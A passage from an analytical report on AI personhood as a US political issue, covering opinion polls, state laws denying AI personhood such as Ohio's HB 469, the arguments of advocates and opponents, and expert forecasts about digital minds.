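That question is weaker evidence than Noble's because it combines two claims. A respondent might oppose personhood for today's systems but have no objection to someone building a system that deserved it. The question also appeared in a long list of statements about restraining AI, with no opposing statements. Another question in the survey did offer an opposing statement, and 73% chose the side that rejected legal rights for AI. But that side also included strong rights for people over their own data, which many voters would want anyway.

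Support for AI personhood may be even lower than 13%, the share who disagreed with ruling it out. That share includes the 9% of respondents who strongly disagreed. In the same survey, 8% strongly disagreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment, and 8% strongly disagreed that people should have power over their personal data. Few voters can hold those views. Strong disagreement never went above 4% in the first group of statements, so some respondents had probably grown tired or careless by the time they reached the one on personhood.

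*Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* notes that surveys in Japan, China and Thailand, like those in the United States, generally found that only a minority favoured any legal rights for robots. This suggests that American reluctance isn't unusual, though those surveys predate current chatbots.

### How 38% and 11% can both be right

AIMS found that 38% of adults supported legal rights for sentient AI in 2023, while Noble found that 11% of registered voters supported eventual eligibility for rights or personhood in 2026. The questions differ enough that they could explain the gap without any change in opinion, though support may also have fallen sharply between the surveys.

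AIMS asked whether AI should have rights if it is sentient. Someone who doesn't expect AI to become sentient can support those rights and still tell Noble that AI is a tool.

In the 2024 AIMS wave, 35% of adults thought sentient AI was possible. If the 38% who support rights were no more likely than anyone else to think so, only about 13% of adults (0.38 × 0.35) would hold both views. Supporters are probably more likely to think sentient AI is possible, which would make the true share higher.

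A summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI allows a more direct comparison. It reports that support for legal rights in the 2023 AIMS data was 26.8% for AI in general and 37.7% for sentient AI. The summary is second-hand, but its figures for sentient AI match the published ones. On these numbers, specifying sentience accounts for about 11 points of the 27-point gap between AIMS and Noble. Agreement that torturing AI is wrong also rose, from 61% to 76%, when the question specified sentient AI.

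The answer choices probably explain most of the remaining 16 points. AIMS respondents could "somewhat agree" with a statement supporting rights, while Noble's respondents had to weigh rights against treating AI as a tool that humans control. A voter who wants both human control of AI and a law against cruelty to any system that can feel could agree with the AIMS statement, but would probably choose the tool option in Noble's poll. Noble's wording also mentioned personhood, which sounds like a much bigger step than a right to protection.

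The percentages have different bases too. Pauketat and colleagues calculate agreement among people who expressed an opinion, whereas Noble's 11% is a share of everyone, including the 12% who weren't sure. Excluding the unsure raises Noble's figure only to 12.5%.

Another survey shows what happens when people have a middle option. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (2025) reports the views of 353 adults who had used an AI tool for mental health or emotional support. Of these, 38% chose limited rights for some very advanced AI systems, 8% chose eventual rights similar to those of humans, 34% chose no rights and 20% weren't sure. Few people wanted human-like rights, but 46% wanted rights of some kind. (The 38% here has nothing to do with the 38% in AIMS.)

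| Survey | Does the question specify sentience? | Answers on offer | Support for rights or personhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | Yes | Degrees of agreement | 38% |
| Verasight, 2025, users of AI for emotional support | No | No rights, limited rights, human-like rights, not sure | 46% |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | No | Degrees of agreement with a ban on personhood | 13% at most |
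| Noble, June 2026 | No | A tool, eligible for rights or personhood, not sure | 11% |

The sponsors have their own preferences about AI personhood. Brakel opposes it on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and describes the Sentience Institute as a long-standing advocate. Each organisation's wording produced more of the answer it would welcome. That doesn't make either result false, but a campaigner could honestly quote whichever one supports their position.

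Opinion may still have changed somewhat between 2023 and 2026, as AI became far more prominent. The samples also differed, since AIMS surveyed all adults while Noble reported on registered voters. Pollsters would have to ask similar samples the same question over time to separate a change of opinion from a change of wording.

### Party, age, religion and chatbot use

Republicans and Democrats barely differ on AI rights. In Noble's poll, 11% of each party's supporters favoured eventual eligibility, as did 12% of independents. The parties differ more on regulation. In the same poll, 53% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans thought there was too little government regulation of AI (The Center Square, 2026). This 16-point gap makes it less likely that the two parties' supporters agree about rights only because they think alike about technology. For now, AI rights are nowhere near level 3, which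 requires one of the widest partisan gaps in the country.

Differences by age and race are larger. The Center Square reports that 21% of voters aged 18 to 29 favoured making AI eligible for rights or personhood, nearly twice the overall share. Among Black respondents, 24% did and 62% preferred to treat AI only as a tool. Both groups were less likely than average to say AI had too little regulation. These figures are less certain than those for the full sample because the subgroups are smaller.

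An Associated Press-NORC poll from September 2026 found that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60 about how fast AI is developing, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Young voters' support for protecting AI may not simply come from being comfortable with it, since someone can fear what companies are building and still think it might deserve protection. That support might last as they grow older, but a single poll can't show whether it will.

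The evidence on religion is indirect. In the 2024 AIMS comparison, 36% of the Prolific sample were non-religious, against 22% of the nationally representative one. The researchers warn that a message about AI welfare might therefore seem more persuasive on Prolific than it would to the general public. Yet the less religious sample showed less moral concern for AI. The samples differed in many other ways, so we can't tell what religion contributed, but the result doesn't support the idea that secular people are the natural supporters of AI rights.

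Chatbot use has no simple effect either, and the kind of use may matter more than the amount. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night might have more reason to worry about its feelings than someone who debugs code with it all day. The Prolific sample had far more experience of talking to AI systems and was less likely to believe that any were sentient. By contrast, nearly half of the people Verasight surveyed who use chatbots for emotional support wanted some rights for very advanced AI. Some of them chose the middle option, however, and people who already see chatbots as companions may be more likely to seek emotional support from them.

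### How much do voters care?

The headline results on AI rights show which side people take, but not how much the issue matters to them. A voter who picked "tool" in Noble's poll might see AI personhood as a threat to civilisation, or might hardly care about it.

Other polls about AI come closer to measuring importance. In the September AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the workforce. About half said so about promoting innovation. In a Quinnipiac University poll that autumn, nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails on AI development, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026).

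Even these questions overstate how much AI matters to voters, because someone can promise to reward candidates who support AI guardrails and then vote based on taxes. Hardly anyone names technology in answer to Gallup's open question, so a large majority for guardrails doesn't mean that many people treat AI as a priority. The headline figures on AI rights are even weaker evidence of priority, because they don't cover how people say they would vote.

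Strong opposition to AI personhood doesn't show that people consider the issue important either, because they can be certain about something without spending any time on it. In the Future of Life Institute poll, 59% strongly opposed AI personhood, but strong agreement was common across the items on the list. For example, 69% strongly agreed that AI companies must describe their systems honestly.

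Mike Noble, whose company ran the June poll, said 18% of voters were unsure about AI regulation because the subject is "a novelty among the electorate," The Center Square reports. Only 12% were unsure about AI rights. Voters may have firmer views on rights, but it is also easier to endorse human control of a tool than to judge how much regulation an industry needs. The 38% who weren't sure in 2024 whether sentient AI existed suggest that opinion on AI sentience itself is still unsettled.

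One-sided opinion can keep an issue out of political debate. A party gains by raising an issue when its opponent is on the unpopular side, but with 11% support among both Republicans and Democrats, neither party's politicians have much reason to take that side. If a Republican attacked AI personhood, her Democratic opponent would probably agree, and the campaign would turn to other issues. For AI rights to become salient, either the parties would have to disagree about them or a minority would have to care enough to punish candidates who ignored them. Eleven per cent of registered voters could form a serious pressure group if they cared that much.

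A better survey would ask voters to rank AI rights against other issues, or whether they would reject a candidate they otherwise liked over AI rights. It would also need to ask opponents, because how strongly they feel matters as much as how strongly supporters feel. Until such a survey exists, legislators can reasonably assume that an exclusion law (one that denies AI systems legal personhood or declares them non-sentient) would have majority support and lose them few votes.

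## Where has AI personhood already entered lawmaking and public debate?

Lawmakers took up AI personhood years before most voters had thought about it. The European Parliament proposed a version of it for robots in 2017. In the United States, four states have since passed laws that exclude AI from personhood, and legislators in eight others have introduced similar bills. Two of these measures passed their state House by more than 40 to 1, but one died within two months.

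### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider a new legal status for robots in the long run. Under this status, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

The proposal was mainly about liability. If a robot learns from experience and then injures someone, its manufacturer might argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. In a passage that Alexander and colleagues quote, members of the Parliament asked whether autonomous robots fit an existing legal category or need a new one. They were proposing juristic personhood, which doesn't require that a robot be able to suffer.

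In April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission. They accused the Parliament of overrating what robots could do, and they rejected each existing model for the new status. They argued that if robots were persons in the way humans are, they would acquire human rights such as dignity. The company model didn't fit either, because a company has people who act on its behalf. A trust, in which one party manages assets for another, would still need a human trustee to manage the robot's affairs.

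The Commission never proposed the status. The Parliament changed course in October 2020, declaring in a resolution on civil liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems. Alexander and colleagues describe the same shift elsewhere, in official reports and declarations that warn against treating AI systems as if they were human.

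The Parliament's original resolution was only a request, and mostly specialists debated it. But the experts' objection to the company model has become more important since 2017, because some people now propose companies with no humans behind them.

### Four states with exclusion laws

In 2022, Idaho passed the first American law denying personhood to AI. The law also covers "environmental elements", "nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". Its main target was the "rights of nature" movement, which wants rivers and other natural objects to count as legal persons. AI was almost an afterthought, according to Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola's *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026). ChatGPT didn't exist yet, and most of the public discussion was about environmentalism and animal rights.

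North Dakota followed in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). Its law changes the state's definition of "person" to leave out AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment.

A 2024 Utah law bars governmental entities from granting legal personhood to, or recognising it in, anything in 11 listed categories. The categories include AI, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and weather, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem.

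Tennessee passed the first of these laws to deal only with machines. Its Senate approved the bill 26 to 6 on 6 April 2026, and its House approved it 93 to 2 on 8 April. The law excludes AI, computer algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the state code's definition of "person". According to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, the original bill would also have defined "life" and "natural person" and excluded machines from both.

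Rost lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but it is now law. FastDemocracy records it as Public Chapter 781 and dates it 28 April, while the law firm Orrick dates it 23 April.

None of the four laws declares that AI systems lack sentience. They change little for now, because AI systems had no rights in these states before. Alexander and Caviola think the laws mainly constrain judges, who can arguably make law in the American system. If a statute allows "any person" to sue over a broken contract, a Tennessee judge can no longer interpret that phrase to include an AI system, however capable it becomes. The legislature can still repeal the law by an ordinary majority.

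The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brought the 2015 New York case, has challenged Utah's law on separation-of-powers grounds. The group campaigns for animals, so the first court ruling on an exclusion law may have little to do with AI.

### Bills in other states

Rost found that at least nine legislatures had introduced or passed an exclusion bill, while Alexander and Caviola counted 12 states since 2022. The counts differ partly because Rost's list leaves out some states, such as Wisconsin, where a bill would have barred AI systems from marrying and declared them neither conscious nor sentient.

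Oklahoma came closest to becoming the fifth state with an exclusion law. Its House Bill 3546, from the Republican Cody Maynard, would have denied personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. The first committee to consider it, which Maynard chairs, approved it unanimously, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026). The full House passed it by 94 to 2 on 23 March. A Senate committee also approved it, and by 21 April it was waiting for a floor vote, but *HB 3546*, from the bill tracker PRIA, lists no such vote. BillTrack50's *HB3546* marks the bill as dead on 14 May.

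Missouri legislators have repeatedly tried to pass an "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act". Representative Amato sponsored one version in 2025 (Missouri House of Representatives, *HB 1462*) and another in 2026, when Representative Miller sponsored a near-identical bill. All three would have declared AI systems non-sentient for every purpose under state law.

In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later, the Republican Hunter Abell introduced the state's bill, which had little to do with AI. It opposed what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda" and used Utah's list of 11 categories. Rost reports that South Carolina's bill and another in Missouri used the same list. Neither these bills nor the non-sentience bills had become law by September 2026.

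A more recent proposal comes from a Kentucky Democrat, Representative Adrielle Camuel of Lexington. She has asked for a bill for the 2027 session to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

| State | What the text does | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals, objects and the environment | Law since 2022 |
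| North Dakota | Excludes AI, animals, objects and the environment from "person" | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Bars government bodies from granting or recognising personhood in 11 categories | Law since 2024, with a challenge in court |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software, hardware and machines from "person" | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Denies personhood to AI, animals, objects and the environment | Passed the House, died in the Senate |
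| Ohio | Declares AI non-sentient; bans personhood, marriage, company office and property | In committee; sponsor says it isn't ready |
| Missouri | Several bills, most of them close to Ohio's | Not law by September |
| Wisconsin | Declares AI non-sentient and bans AI marriage | Not law by September |
| Washington, South Carolina | Use Utah's list of 11 categories | Not law by September |
| Kentucky | Confirms that AI is not a person | Requested for the 2027 session |

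Many of the bills share nearly identical text. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a longer study of these bills, describes ample evidence of coordination between states. Legislators often copy one another's bills, but this makes the number of states a poor measure of how many legislatures thought about AI independently.

### Ohio's House Bill 469, clause by clause

The most detailed exclusion bill is Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, which the Republican Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025. Five of its 12 sections deal with what an AI system can be or own, six with the duties of humans and companies, and one with definitions.

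The definitions are broad. AI includes any software that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions" and produce outputs from data, even by following fixed rules, so a chess program from the 1990s would probably qualify. An "owner" is anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates the system. The section also defines "emergent properties" as behaviour the programmers did not anticipate. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for the legislature's research office, points out that the term appears nowhere else in the bill.

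The declaration that got the most attention, in Section 2, would classify AI systems as "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and deny them any form of legal personhood. Officials also could not consider them to have consciousness, self-awareness or "similar traits of living beings".

Sections 3 to 5 would bar an AI system from marrying a human or another AI system, and any attempt would be void. The system also could not serve as an officer, director or manager of a company, or own land, patents, bank accounts or digital assets. Anything it generated or managed would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system.

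Section 6 of the bill places responsibility for harm on "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI". A developer or manufacturer could be liable if a defect caused the harm, but misuse by someone else would not make them liable without proof of negligence or a design defect. Developers' liability is therefore narrower than Signal Ohio suggested when it reported that the bill makes them legally responsible.

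It isn't clear how this would work for chatbots. In a case like that of Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, the user was also the victim. OpenAI would presumably count as an owner as well as a developer, because it operates ChatGPT, but the section doesn't explain how to divide responsibility between an owner and a user. Section 7 would help the parents, because it would require owners to supervise any system that could affect human welfare, and failing to guard against foreseeable risks could count as negligence.

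Under section 8, an AI system could not bear liability, and any attempt to hold it liable would be void. This would prevent a company from blaming its software, but it could also leave some victims with nobody to sue. Suppose an anonymous programmer releases an AI agent that earns cryptocurrency and then defrauds someone in Ohio. A court could not order the agent to repay the victim, even if it controlled enough money to do so. Maritime law avoids a similar problem by letting claimants sue the ship itself.

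Under the safety provisions in sections 9 and 10, developers, manufacturers and owners would have to prioritise mechanisms that prevent harm. Regular risk assessments "may be required", though the bill doesn't specify who would require them. A company could not escape liability just by labelling its system "aligned" or "ethically trained".

Section 11 of the bill would limit when courts can make a parent company pay for what its subsidiary has done (known as piercing the corporate veil). A claimant would have to prove that someone deliberately gave the subsidiary too little money to cover damages, that the corporate structure hid or deflected liability, or that the parent directly controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies to shield itself. Section 12 would make owners and developers report any incident that caused death, serious injury or major property damage.

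The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three hearings, in October and November 2025. Apart from Claggett, two witnesses supported the bill, one from an AI company and one from The Alliance for Secure AI. The only listed opponent was TechNet, a technology industry group. No organisation campaigning for AI rights is on the witness list.

Claggett also chairs the committee that has the bill. In November 2026, he said that none of the committee's eight AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. The legislature had until mid-December to act. He said all the bills, evidently including his own, had problems such as burdens on liberty.

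### Why the sponsors want exclusion

Liability is the most common motive. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Maynard said he wanted to act early so that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". Law professors interviewed for the article agreed that this would be a danger if AI systems became legal persons, but no state had proposed making them so. One of the professors, Michael Froomkin, thought other legal gaps were more urgent. In some states it is unclear whether a chatbot is a product or a service, which affects how an injured person can sue.

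Camuel's case for the Kentucky bill has a similar weakness. In LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, she cites more than 22,000 complaints involving AI that the FBI received in 2025, with losses of over $893 million. These figures show that criminals use AI, but not that any of them escaped punishment by blaming it.

Several sponsors give religious reasons. Claggett cites *imago Dei*, the doctrine that only humans bear God's image. He told reporters that "it makes no difference the ability of a donkey to speak", because a talking donkey would still not be human. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), Senator Mark Pody said he wanted to separate man-made systems from "God-created life". Someone who holds this view has no reason to wait for better evidence about machine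 consciousness.

Marriage attracted the most publicity, including a monologue by the late-night host Stephen Colbert about the Ohio bill. Claggett's own aim was to stop AI systems from acquiring the powers of a spouse, such as making medical or financial decisions for someone else. Maynard mentioned people who try to marry their AI companions, and told Public Radio Tulsa that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026).

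The Tennessee sponsors also pointed to AI candidates on election ballots, companies with robot chief executives, and teenagers who had killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots. The suicides are the weakest reason for an exclusion law, because a chatbot can encourage a teenager to harm himself whether or not it is a legal person, and Tennessee's definition doesn't restrict what it can tell him. Maynard seems to have recognised this. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026) describes his separate bill to protect minors from harmful chatbots.

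In North Dakota, Republican sponsor Cole Christensen said he introduced his bill because groups such as the World Economic Forum wanted to "phase out Congress", according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*.

Most lead sponsors are Republicans, but the votes don't follow party lines closely. Oklahoma's bill had eight Republican sponsors and one Democratic sponsor. Republicans hold 75 of the 99 seats in the Tennessee House, so at least 18 Democrats must have voted for the law there. The Tennessee Senate may have split by party, since it had six Democrats and six votes were cast against the bill.

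The word "personhood" already has a partisan meaning in American politics because of abortion. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that states that have denied personhood to AI have also declared embryos to be people. It argues that the two positions are hard to reconcile, since people who defend embryos' personhood often appeal to what an embryo could become, and AI systems might also come to share human characteristics. A conservative could reply that an embryo is already human and software never will be. Claggett makes the same point with his donkey example.

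### Can a legislature decide whether machines are conscious?

Critics object most strongly to the declarations that AI is not sentient. Experts disagree about whether a computer could be conscious, and a vote in Ohio can't settle the question. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, legislators have taken little advice from people who study consciousness or AI.

Supporters of HB 469 can reasonably reply that legislatures often define things for legal purposes without making a scientific claim. A law that treats a company as a person doesn't imply that the company has a body. The bill would make AI systems non-sentient only "under the laws of this state", which a judge could read as a rule about how to treat them. But Claggett hasn't relied on that defence. He has said that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient", which is a prediction about machines that he can't support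 with a statute.

Rost's more practical objection is that the laws don't distinguish current AI systems from future ones, and none has a sunset clause, which would end the law unless legislators renewed it. He accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, so the declarations may well be right about them. He suggests a ten-year limit, or an automatic review if a body such as the National Academies reports a major change in the science. Britain handles animal sentience similarly, with a standing committee that advises Parliament as the evidence develops.

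Rost goes too far in claiming that every such law closes the question permanently. A legislature could reopen it with another vote, although repealing a law is harder than letting one expire. He also warns that exclusion laws could discourage research, as happened with research on gun violence. In 1996, Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using funds to promote gun control, and federal money for research on gun violence fell by 96%. But that restriction applied to the agency's own budget, and none of the exclusion laws covers research funding, as Rost admits.

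Alexander and Caviola make a different argument, that some form of personhood might be useful even for machines that feel nothing. They cite the legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that an AI agent with property and contracts would have something to lose if it broke the law. A court could fine it or cut off its access to computing power. Alexander and Caviola don't claim to know whether this would work, and they accept that property could also help a dangerous system gain power. They prefer narrow bans, such as on AI voting or marriage, to a ban on all legal status for AI.

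These critics are persuasive about the declarations of non-sentience, which add little to the liability rules that most sponsors want. They are less persuasive about the plain bans on personhood, because a legislature that later wants to let an AI agent hold a bank account can amend the law.

### Companies without people

While state legislators were banning AI personhood, Argentine President Javier Milei proposed a juristic form of it, similar to the legal personhood of companies. He outlined his plan for "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*. According to Brakel, Milei conceded that letting AI systems "exercise independent judgement in unpredictable environments entails real risks".

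AI may also be able to run a company without becoming a legal person. A corporation is already a legal person, and Alexander and Caviola note that the exclusion laws don't address whether a non-person can run it. Ohio's HB 469 would close this gap in that state by keeping AI systems out of company management, but it hasn't passed. In 2025 the legislature of Delaware, the legal home of many of the largest American companies, told the state's AI commission to design a regulatory "sandbox" for testing AI agents. The sandbox wouldn't make an agent a legal person, but it could let companies test, under supervision, how much of their business an agent can run.

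The main economic problem is who pays when such a company causes harm. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability, which means a victim can claim only what the entity owns (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

Limited liability is riskier with AI entities because an owner can create them at almost no cost. In a hypothetical case, an operator holds $1 million of capital in one company, which causes a $1 million accident, and the victim can recover the whole sum. If the operator instead divides the business among 100 AI entities with $10,000 each, the victim can recover only the $10,000 held by the entity that caused the accident. A minimum capital requirement for each entity doesn't help much when the owner can keep dividing the business.

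Insurance doesn't easily solve the problem either. Insurers rely on accidents happening independently, so that premiums from many policyholders cover the losses of a few. But many AI entities would run on the same model, so a single defect could make them all fail at once. Zucca concludes that the model's developer has the most influence over the risk but bears only a small share of the cost under current liability rules.

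Some opponents of AI personhood still expect AI systems to gain some kind of legal status. Ehrett (2026) criticises the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, written for the Institute for Family Studies, but thinks current social and legal trends point to its eventual political recognition. He argues that law develops by analogy and that the rights of business corporations provide one. If he is right, the first serious fight in a legislature could be over company law, with businesses supporting personhood.

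### Historians, a pope and campaigners

Several prominent people spoke out against AI personhood in 2026. Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, raised the issue at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, and Brakel quotes his warning about "corporations without humans" that could lobby politicians and sue people in court. Pope Leo XIV wrote in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Brakel also cites, that responsibility lies with the people who design and deploy AI systems, not with the systems themselves.

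The Future of Life Institute has done the most sustained campaigning. Its chairman, Max Tegmark, said that giving robots rights would be "the dumbest thing we have ever done in human history". Brakel, also arguing for the institute, says a company could set up an AI entity, let it take risks the company would never take in its own name, and allow it to fail when something went wrong. He argues that AI systems with free-speech rights could flood public debate at almost no cost, and might sue to overturn rules that require labels on AI-generated content. He also doubts that fines or the threat of being switched off would deter an AI system as they deter a person. Salib and Goldstein take the opposite view on deterrence, and nobody has strong evidence either way.

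Hoel and Aguirre (2026) added a longer academic case in November with *The Rights Monster*. They argue that only a conscious being could deserve natural-type personhood, and that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They think that even if current systems were conscious, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because frontier AI increasingly works in swarms, which makes it hard to say which part would be the person. The last claim will probably be the most disputed, because someone could accept that a swarm isn't a single person and still object to making it suffer.

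The opposition is politically varied. Move to Amend (2026), a group that campaigns against corporate power, says that only human beings should have power, "Not corporations. Not AI". It would agree with Ehrett and the Republican sponsors on this, but on few other issues. The list of opponents is still less varied than it looks, because Tegmark, Brakel and Anthony Aguirre all work for the Future of Life Institute.

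A few small organisations take the other side. The Sentience Institute, known for its surveys, argues that legal rights improved the lives of groups of humans who had lacked them and would probably do the same for other sentient beings. The AI Rights Institute and the United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR) also campaign for AI systems to have rights. According to Brakel, UFAIR wants much more than the rights of a company. It has compared bans on AI personhood to the laws that once denied women the vote, and he thinks this comparison makes it easy to present a corporate liability shield as a civil rights cause. But UFAIR could oppose liability shields and still want AI systems to have rights.

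### A level 1 issue with near-unanimous votes

AI personhood is therefore at level 1 in the United States. Legislatures have held hearings and passed laws, but national coverage has been occasional and almost nobody names the issue as a national problem. It meets parts of the test for level 2, because pollsters have started to ask about it and some famous people have taken sides. But most of the American politicians involved are state legislators. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws didn't address personhood, according to SAN, and his stance on personhood has played no visible part in the dispute. Milei's article is a better example of a national politician taking a position, though one article isn't a recurring controversy, even in Argentina.

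The lopsided votes suggest there is little conflict. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports virtually no organised opposition to the exclusion bills. TechNet, an industry group, is an exception, but it has reasons to dislike HB 469's liability rules whatever it thinks of AI rights. The polls also give legislators little reason to vote against exclusion.

A vote of 94 to 2 doesn't show whether legislators care about the issue or simply have no reason to object, but what happened to two bills afterwards suggests it is a low priority. Oklahoma's senators let a bill die that had met almost no resistance in the House. Claggett leads the committee that could advance his own bill, but the committee held no further hearings on it in the year after November 2025.

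The apparent consensus has also been tested only by votes on whether to deny AI systems a status they don't have, which takes nothing away from anyone at present. A bill to let an AI agent own property or run a company would be a harder test, because businesses might want it, and legislators would then have to choose between those businesses and the 77% of voters who see AI as a tool.

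## What do forecasts say about AI rights as a political issue?

In a 2025 survey, the median expert gave AI rights a 37.5% chance of becoming one of the five most contentious issues in American politics within ten years of someone creating a digital mind. Such a mind may not exist by 2036, or ever. Adjusting the forecast to end in 2036 lowers the chance to roughly 8% to 12%, not counting disputes over AI systems that only seem conscious. Most questions about AI rights on forecasting websites concern changes in the law, which can happen without many voters noticing.

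### Who the experts were

Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). Eighteen did research on digital minds, 18 worked in AI research or policy, and 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics. Seven were professional forecasters, and four claimed no specific expertise.

Caviola and Saad found their participants through research groups on digital minds, academic networks, AI organisations and their own contacts. They acknowledge that this probably favoured people who take digital minds unusually seriously. Someone who thinks machine consciousness is nonsense is unlikely to join a research group on it, or to spend 68 minutes, the median time, on a questionnaire about it. Most participants also had some connection to effective altruism, AI safety or the website LessWrong, where people often discuss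 such possibilities. These connections don't prove that participants were biased, since studying the subject could also give people good reasons to worry about it.

In PRISM's podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola offers some evidence against a large bias. Dreksler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers chosen for their publications rather than any interest in digital minds, and they gave similar dates. But those researchers were forecasting systems with any subjective experience, while Caviola and Saad counted only systems whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly as high as a typical human's. Getting similar dates under this stricter definition suggests that Caviola and Saad's participants did expect digital minds sooner than other researchers do. The comparison also covers only the dates, not the political forecast.

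Estimates varied widely by type of expertise. The median estimate of the chance that a digital mind would exist by 2040 was 50.5% among researchers on digital minds, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, too few to settle anything, but they had the least professional stake in digital minds of all the participants.

For the political questions, all participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system, the broad type that includes today's chatbots, and that it would exist by 2040, even if they found this implausible. The assumption gave them a common starting point, but it also means their answers don't apply to a world in which no digital mind appears.

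### A median without a consensus

Caviola and Saad asked how likely digital mind rights were to become one of the "top 5 most contentious political issues" in the United States within ten years of the first digital mind. That outcome corresponds to level 3 on the four-level scale, and they didn't ask about level 4.

Fifty people answered. The mean was 43.5%, six points above the median, because some participants gave very high figures. The middle half of the answers spanned 58.8 percentage points (the interquartile range). That half might have run from 15% to about 74%, for example.

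That is a very wide spread. If people picked numbers between 0 and 100 at random, the middle half would span about 50 points. The experts may have been guessing, or they may have held confident but conflicting views. Either way, the median of 37.5% doesn't represent a shared belief that the chance is a bit over one in three, because at least a quarter of the participants put it at about 59% or higher.

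The table compares this answer with three other forecasts for the tenth year after the first digital mind. "Citizens" here means human adults in countries where digital minds exist.

| Forecast | Median | Mean | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that digital mind rights become a top-five contentious issue in the US | 37.5% | 43.5% | 58.8 points |
| Share of citizens who believe digital minds exist | 60% | 62.5% | 27.5 points |
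| Share who favour basic protection from harm | 50% | 51.7% | 33.5 points |
| Share who favour civil rights as well | 30% | 32.3% | 25 points |

Some of the difference in spread comes from the type of question. A confident expert can give a political event a probability near 0% or 100%, but hardly anyone would forecast that 0% or 100% of citizens will hold a given opinion. The word "contentious" probably also added to the spread, because one participant might have taken it to mean the gap between the parties and another how heated televised debate would be.

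Some experts reasoned that digital minds would campaign for themselves, while others thought human problems would crowd them out. In a separate commentary, Caviola and Saad list this question among those on which participants disagreed, but neither includes it among his own biggest differences with the participants.

### Belief, protection and rights

If the 60% forecast is right, belief in digital minds will have to grow a great deal from 2024, when 17% of American adults in the AIMS survey thought that sentient AI existed. Support for rights would not have to grow, because 38% already backed legal rights for sentient AI in the 2023 survey, and the experts forecast 30% support for civil rights. The questions aren't equivalent, since "legal rights" could mean only protection from cruelty, while Caviola and Saad gave self-ownership as an example of a civil right. Still, the experts seem to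 expect the public to recognise digital minds but remain reluctant to give them much power. Only 10% of the experts thought that a majority would favour civil rights.

One of Caviola's own experiments, which he describes to PRISM, gives some reason to doubt that belief will spread so easily. He and Ali Ladak asked more than 1,000 Americans to imagine a colleague in 2100, Emma, who turns out to be an AI system that looks and behaves exactly like a person. Participants rated how far Emma had real feelings on a scale from 0 to 100, and on average placed her just above ChatGPT and far below an ant. Participants still rated her below the ant when told to assume that all experts agreed she was conscious.

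In the most favourable version, Emma was a childhood friend, and surgeons had replaced her brain with chips, neuron by neuron. This Emma scored above the ant, but closer to it than to a chimpanzee. People are poor at predicting how they will feel about a technology they have never encountered, so a real Emma might score higher. Individual ratings also varied widely, which matters for politics because a divided public can argue about an issue even if the average person is sceptical.

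The median expert gave an 80% chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently ask for legal protection without prompting, and a 70% chance that as many would claim civil rights. Ten thousand isn't many if companies can copy software cheaply. The gap between that 70% and the 37.5% chance of a major political issue suggests that the experts didn't think such demands would be enough to create one.

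### A worked estimate for 2036

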